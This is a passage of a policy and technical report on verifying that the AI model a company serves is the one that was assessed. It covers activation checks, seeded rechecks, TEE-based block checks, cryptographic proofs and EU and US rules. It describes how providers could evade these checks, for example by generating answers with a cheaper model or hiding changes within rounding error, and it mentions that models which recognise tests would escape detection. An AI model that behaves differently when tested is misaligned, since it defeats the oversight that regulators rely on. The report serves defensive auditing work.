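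Programmers can remove most of this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a method called deterministic inference. The auditor can then demand an exact match, so a dishonest provider cannot hide a small change. Thinking Machines Lab, which published such software in 2025, has reported a slowdown of about 5 percent in its own training runs. But the auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, so auditing a company that uses three types of chip would require a matching computer for each.

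Without deterministic inference, the auditor has to accept answers within a tolerance band. The auditor sets the band by running the genuine model on several kinds of hardware and measuring how much the results vary.

### TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to choosing a token. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them for each token. Rounding disturbs large activations less than small ones, so the provider saves only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. This record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to save every activation from that layer for all 32 tokens.

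The auditor then feeds the question and the finished answer into the model together. The model can process all these tokens in parallel, which is much faster than writing them one at a time. For each record, the auditor counts how many of the 128 activations differ in their rough size (the exponent of the stored number) and rejects the answer if there are more than 38:

| What the provider ran | Activations that differed, out of 128 |
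|---|---|
| The right model, on other GPUs or with other software | At most 28 |
| The right model with an added system prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The test also checks smaller differences between activations of roughly the same size, which let it distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit calculations. The margin was small for 8-bit calculations, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight extra training or a minor change of prompt would be harder to detect. Still, the method needs little enough computation to be practical. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), untrusted computers generated text to help train the model, and validators used TOPLOC to check randomly chosen work up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced it.

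The activations that TOPLOC checks prove that the genuine model processed an answer, but not that it generated it. A dishonest provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run the genuine model over the finished text once to get the right activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so the provider would still save money.

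Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Many services choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, the auditor can reproduce the noise and work out which token should have won. The size of a discrepancy is

δ = (s<sub>a</sub> + T g<sub>a</sub>) − (s<sub>p</sub> + T g<sub>p</sub>)

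where *a* is the auditor's token, *p* is the provider's, *s* is a token's score, *g* is its noise and *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the auditor calculates totals of 5.30 for "blue", 5.29 for "red" and 2.10 for "green". If the provider returned "red", the discrepancy is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "green", the discrepancy is 3.20, which almost certainly has another cause.

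More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. For three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, a switch to 4-bit weights was typically detectable within a few hundred tokens. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits was a subtler change and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second method in the same paper compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it has the same gap as TOPLOC.

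A wide tolerance band makes small changes harder to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest results varied so much across GPUs that the main test missed a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1. One popular program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, and the researchers decided not to count that difference as normal variation. The auditor has to make a similar decision about every permitted configuration, as Texas did about the ExpressVote's copyright picture.

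Anyone can already use this method on a public model by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. But a provider could run the genuine model for requests at temperature zero and a different model for the rest. Most customers use other temperatures, and they can check those outputs only if the provider lets them choose the seed.

### How many requests to recheck

Suppose a provider secretly swaps the model for 1 percent of requests, and the auditor rechecks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are genuine is

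0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

If a provider swaps the model on 1 percent of requests and an auditor rechecks 300 requests at random, the auditor misses the swap about 5 percent of the time. The chance of missing it is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, where *p* is the share of requests swapped and *n* is the number rechecked. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the auditor needs to recheck about 3/*p* requests. If the provider swaps only one request in 1,000, an auditor who rechecks 300 will miss the swap 74 percent of the time and would need to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

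These numbers are small compared with those needed for testing from outside. Gao's test would need about 2.5 million answers to detect a 1 percent swap, whereas an auditor who reruns requests can judge each answer separately.

The calculation assumes that rechecks are never wrong. If they wrongly failed 1 percent of honest answers, 300 rechecks would produce three false alarms on average, as many failures as the swap itself would cause. The false-alarm rate for a single answer must therefore be far below the share of swaps the auditor is looking for. Short answers are a problem because DiFR may need hundreds of tokens to recognise a quantised model.

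The provider also has to log every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will check. It could give each user a signed receipt with the hash of the logged request and answer. The auditor could then ask some users for their receipts and check that the log contains those entries. Rechecking also compromises users' privacy unless they agree to let the auditor see their conversations or the recheck runs in a TEE.

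### Rechecking closed weights with AFTUNE

A company that keeps its weights secret may refuse to give an auditor a copy. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTUNE, a system that keeps the weights with the provider. It divides the model into blocks of a few layers each. The check works like this:

1. While the model answers a request, the provider saves the activations that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the client.
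2. The client later chooses a block.
3. A TEE loads that block's weights and saved activations, and checks their hashes.
4. The TEE reruns the block and compares the output with the saved output.

The model runs at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs, and the TEE needs memory for only one block at a time. Recording the activations slowed Qwen3-14B's answers by 7 to 15 percent, and checking a block took 17.5 to 27 seconds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slowdown was 4 to 14 percent and checking a block took 6 to 13 seconds. Each request needed 1 to 4 megabytes of storage.

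If the provider swaps the whole model, checking any block will reveal it. A change to a single block is easier to miss. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four. Suppose the provider alters one block for 1 percent of requests, and the client checks one random block in each of 300 requests. The client then has a 69 percent chance of missing the change, compared with 5 percent if the provider had swapped the whole model for the same share of requests.

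Jin and colleagues also tested whether a provider could hide tampering within the rounding errors. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, it sometimes could, because the changes needed to alter an answer were about as small as the errors. With 32-bit numbers the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so the researchers recommend 32 bits as the minimum for checking answers. This is a serious drawback, because 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory as the 16-bit numbers most services use. The timings above are probably for 16-bit numbers, since bfloat16 was the default in the experiments.

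AFTUNE still depends on TEEs, so the physical attacks apply to it as well. But only the checks run in TEEs, so a regulator would have far fewer machines to guard than if every answer came from a TEE.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A cryptographic proof needs neither a trusted chip nor a second run of the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The provider can make this value by hashing the weights in pieces and combining the hashes into a root hash, as VotingWorks does with the software on its machines. Adding random data to each piece prevents anyone from confirming a guess about its contents.

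For each answer, the provider then proves that it has weights matching the commitment and that running the model with them on the question gives that answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns that this is true and nothing else about the weights. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server creates the proof and the client checks it.

A method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s illustrates how a checker can avoid repeating the whole calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider says that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

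A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a matrix by one column is much less work than multiplying two matrices. For example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The provider says that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and the checker picks r = (1, 10).
- Br is (65, 87), so A(Br) is (239, 543). Cr is also (239, 543), and C passes.
- If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (239, 553), and C would fail.

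A wrong C can pass only if its errors cancel for the chosen r. If the checker uses suitable arithmetic and picks each number in r at random from two billion possibilities, the chance of this is at most one in two billion. The provider must not know r before it commits to C, so proof systems usually calculate the random numbers from a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far.

In Freivalds's method, the checker has to see the matrices A and B. A zero-knowledge proof instead gives the checker commitments to A and B and a few random combinations of the committed numbers, with random data added to hide the originals. The proof also has to cover steps other than multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, often by proving that each result appears in a fixed table.

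### How long a proof takes

Proofs have become much faster since 2025, when Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days. Their estimate used zkLLM, a 2024 system, and assumed a separate proof for every token. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in a minute and a half. The paper also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which the model uses for each token.

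| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | Yes |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Sable and FlashProve each ran on one GPU, but the GPUs were of different kinds. Older or less specialised software can be far slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took 104 seconds on an ordinary processor.

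The systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the point where the answer stops, and the random choices, which depend on a number from the client. By default, FlashProve proves only the highest-scoring token after each passage. It doesn't check random choices, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the proof still passes.

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. Each proof also reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for public models. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes and don't leak this information, but each commitment to the weights can cover at most 688,127 batches.

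Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long. Nobody is likely to prove every answer at that speed, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 300 of them would cost about $19. Each new version also requires a new commitment to its weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model. At that rate, committing to a model with 400 billion weights would take 14 to 16 hours.

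### Proving a model that nobody serves

Sable and FlashProve work with whole numbers, so they replace the original model with an integer version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original 86.3 percent of the time. The integer versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

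The provider has to serve this integer version to the public. If it serves the ordinary model instead, it often cannot prove an honest answer. Song considers this a fundamental flaw of such systems, but a regulator could address it by auditing and certifying the integer version. The provider would have to accept slightly worse answers and give up some of the software that makes its service fast.

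Song's system, FlashProve-Next, instead proves that randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation are correct to within rounding error. This takes less work but gives a much weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit from almost half to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far, Song has reported complete proofs mainly for small models, including a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights that took 450 seconds to produce.

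Other researchers also save time by sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some of a model's layers and reports one run with a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* records a commitment to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals randomly chosen paths through the network. But each proof includes the weights along its path, so a company with a secret model could use the method only sparingly.

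### Choosing a method

An auditor who is allowed to hold the weights should start by rerunning a sample of the model's answers, which takes little compute and doesn't depend on the provider's chips. Attestation is better for a user who wants to check every answer, if someone other than the AI company guards the servers. Cryptographic proofs are most useful for a small random sample or a disputed answer, where the parties may not agree on an auditor or a chip maker to trust.

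With each method, the auditor must confirm during the audit that the published hash or commitment belongs to the model that was tested. The rest of the serving stack must be verified in the same way as the weights. None of the methods would detect a model that recognises tests.

| | Hardware attestation | Rerunning a sample | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 3% on a busy GPU | One fast pass per recheck; AFTUNE also slows every answer by 4–15% | 41 to 93 times the original calculation |
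| Largest model in these tests | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 400 billion |
| Root of trust | The chip maker and whoever guards the servers | The auditor's computer, or a TEE | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
| Answers covered | Every answer the user checks | A random sample | Every answer that comes with a proof |
| If the provider swaps 1% of answers | Those answers lack a valid attestation | 300 rechecks find it about 95% of the time | The provider can't prove those answers |
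| Main weakness | Physical attacks | Changes within the tolerance band, or answers missing from the log | The provider has to serve an integer version or accept a weaker guarantee |

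## What AI rules say about changes after assessment

No current AI rule in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to prove that the model it serves is the one that was assessed. The commitments six American companies have made to the White House don't require this either. The laws instead require a company to reassess or report again when it changes a model significantly, and the company usually decides whether a change is significant.

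### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. This assessment checks the system against the act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

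Suppose a provider assesses a program for sorting job applications, with a plan to retrain it every month:

| Later change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within the planned limits | No | The provider planned it |
| Correcting a misspelt button | No | Unplanned, but compliance is unaffected |
| Unplanned retraining that makes it too inaccurate for older applicants | Yes | It affects compliance |
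| Selling it as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss | Yes | The purpose is new |

The first row depends on a rule for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider decided on them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Change control plans for American medical devices work similarly, but the FDA reviews those plans. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes.

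The provider also keeps the reference, because it must store the technical documentation, which identifies the system's version, for ten years. The act doesn't require a hash. National authorities can demand the documentation and, if that isn't enough, the source code. They can also inspect without warning and buy products under a false identity, which makes it harder for a provider to prepare a special copy for them. If they find a substantial modification that the provider never assessed, they can order it to correct or withdraw the system. The provider also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

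These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other regulated products.

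Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new law clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market by then. In general, the high-risk rules will cover an older system only if its design changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring program in November 2027 and avoid the assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, which gives it a reason not to improve the program.

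### When a modified general-purpose model counts as new

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under guidelines the European Commission published that July, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after starting the main training run. By this reasoning, GPT-4o remained the same model through all five major updates in its first year. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

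The guidelines set a different test for a company that modifies somebody else's model. It normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold for that model is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Ten million tokens of extra training, which is more than enough to remove a model's refusals, would therefore take

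6 × 405 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

This is about 500,000 times below the threshold, and quantising the weights may need no training. The Commission calls its threshold only indicative. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a model still behaves as it did when tested.

### Model reports in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its most serious risks and why the developer considers them acceptable.

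The developer must update the report if it has grounds to believe those reasons no longer hold, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

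The duty to assess before release is stronger than anything in the American laws, but it depends on the developer noticing that a change matters. If the code had existed in April 2025, OpenAI would probably not have updated its report for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because its tests had not revealed the problem.

The code's model documentation form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. The form suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. Anyone could use the hash as a reference to check a downloaded copy of a public model, but a web address shows only where to find a closed model, not which weights are running there.

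### The Commission's access to weights and servers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement. The Commission can also evaluate a model directly under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission) if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU.

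The act mentions access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation has been in force since 10 August.

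An evaluator with this access could hash the weights on the servers that run the public service, read the live system prompt and rerun a sample of answers. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluator's work, which would make it harder for the provider to recognise the same questions in a later test.

However, the regulation doesn't tell evaluators to compare the deployed model with an assessed one. They may have no reference hash for a closed model unless the Commission recorded one during an earlier evaluation. The Commission also has to state its reasons and set a deadline when it requests access, so a provider that had swapped the model would have time to restore the assessed one. Casino inspectors can check a slot machine at random, but the AI Office can evaluate a model only on one of the two grounds.

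The Commission would have to show that the provider had neglected a duty, for example by supplying misleading information or failing to assess a new risk, because a mismatch would not automatically break the law. It could then fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It has five years to impose a fine, but the implementing regulation doesn't require providers to keep old weights or logs for that long, so an investigator might be unable to establish which version had been running.

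### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

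The transparency report includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a hash, a version number or a statement that the evaluators tested the released version, and it doesn't give any agency the power to inspect models.

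California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a report, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company could be liable if it claimed to have tested the released weights for such risks, knowing it had tested different weights. An honest mistake would not be a violation if the statement was reasonable at the time. Evidence would most likely come from an employee, and the law protects safety staff who report violations.

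Companies would have to report few substitutions as incidents. An unauthorised change to the weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 would not have qualified under this provision, because it did not alter the weights and xAI reported no injuries.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same trigger for modified models as California's law and the same gaps in the transparency report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years that identifies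 the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models.

New York could close the gap without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking power of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad. An office within the department may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could require developers to report the hash of each model they release, though checking the reported hash would still require some form of inspection.

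### Federal vetting and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the federal government up to a month before release to examine the most advanced models for national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. In September ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and other advocates wrote to Trump that the framework for these reviews was confidential and should be public. ARI also wrote that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government checks that a company releases the version it reviewed.

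The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

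The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, have since accepted. By 31 December each must form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the listed commitments requires anyone to check which version the public uses.

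The rules compare like this:

| Rule | Who holds the reference | Who can inspect | What follows a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider; no hash required | National authorities | An order to correct or withdraw the system, or a fine, if the change was substantial and unassessed |
| EU, general-purpose models | The provider; the voluntary code suggests a hash only for distributed files | The Commission and its experts | A fine or restrictions, if the provider broke a duty |
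| California's SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; up to $1 million for a false statement or missing report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not specified, unless the new office makes a rule | Not specified | Not specified; up to $3 million for a repeated false statement or missing report |
| White House Accord deadlines | Not specified | An auditor the company hires | Not specified |

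### Proposals for outside inspection

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a federal law that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for the law, including outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Amodei had suggested in an earlier essay that these evaluators should have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. An evaluator who can see the release system can more easily notice a late change of weights than one who tests a checkpoint through an API. But the company can withdraw that access unless a law guarantees it.

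In *Send Them In*, Leicht calls for permanent outside observers who can read a company's internal messages, examine its logs and question its executives. Leicht argues that they should oversee the company rather than individual models, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about training, long before release. This is a good reason not to rely on version checks alone, but observers would still need a reference hash to know whether the company had deployed the model whose training they watched.

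*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues for auditing AI developers by comparing their published safety plans with company accounts. If Walmart had to publish its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to trust it. There is likewise no mechanism for verifying that AI developers follow their plans. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a draft of the state's SB 53 required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include the audits.

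*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the most detailed published audit design, argues that with private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the technical expertise. It grades audits by how much assurance they give, from a review over a limited period to continuous checks that should withstand deception by the company. Only an audit near the top of this scale could show, months later, that the deployed model was still the one assessed.

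Much of this assessment system doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal from OpenAI and finds that it specifies how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the measurement methods or who would do the assessments. This suits OpenAI, because it would be free of state laws before anyone was ready to inspect it.

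### Objections to inspection

If AI companies help write the law, they may shape it to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. Leading companies can afford months of outside testing more easily than a new competitor can. This is a reasonable objection to requiring costly tests, but a weak objection to requiring companies to record hashes, which costs almost nothing. Most of the duties in California's and New York's laws also apply only to large developers.

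In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. The same concern applies to the White House Accord, because each company hires its own auditor, much as ES&S hired the laboratory that examined its voting machines. The Commission's rules offer more protection, because before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

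Inspection can also expose trade secrets, because an evaluator with access to the weights could leak them or have them stolen. The Commission must therefore assess an expert's security before appointing them, and experts must keep what they learn confidential. Hardware attestation, or an inspection on the provider's premises, would reduce the risk further because the evaluator wouldn't need to take a copy. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from their published reports, but a developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

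Prior approval could also delay security fixes. If a regulator took 30 days to approve each change, a newly discovered way around a model's filters would stay open for a month. Letting companies return to an approved version without a new review would only partly help, because the older version may have the same weakness.

A regulator could avoid most of the delay by requiring companies to record a fix immediately and have it assessed later, as Britain does with minor updates to online gambling games. Computing the hash for that record takes about seven minutes even for an 810-gigabyte model, at two gigabytes a second. The public would use some versions before anyone outside the company had examined them, but an inspector would know which ones.
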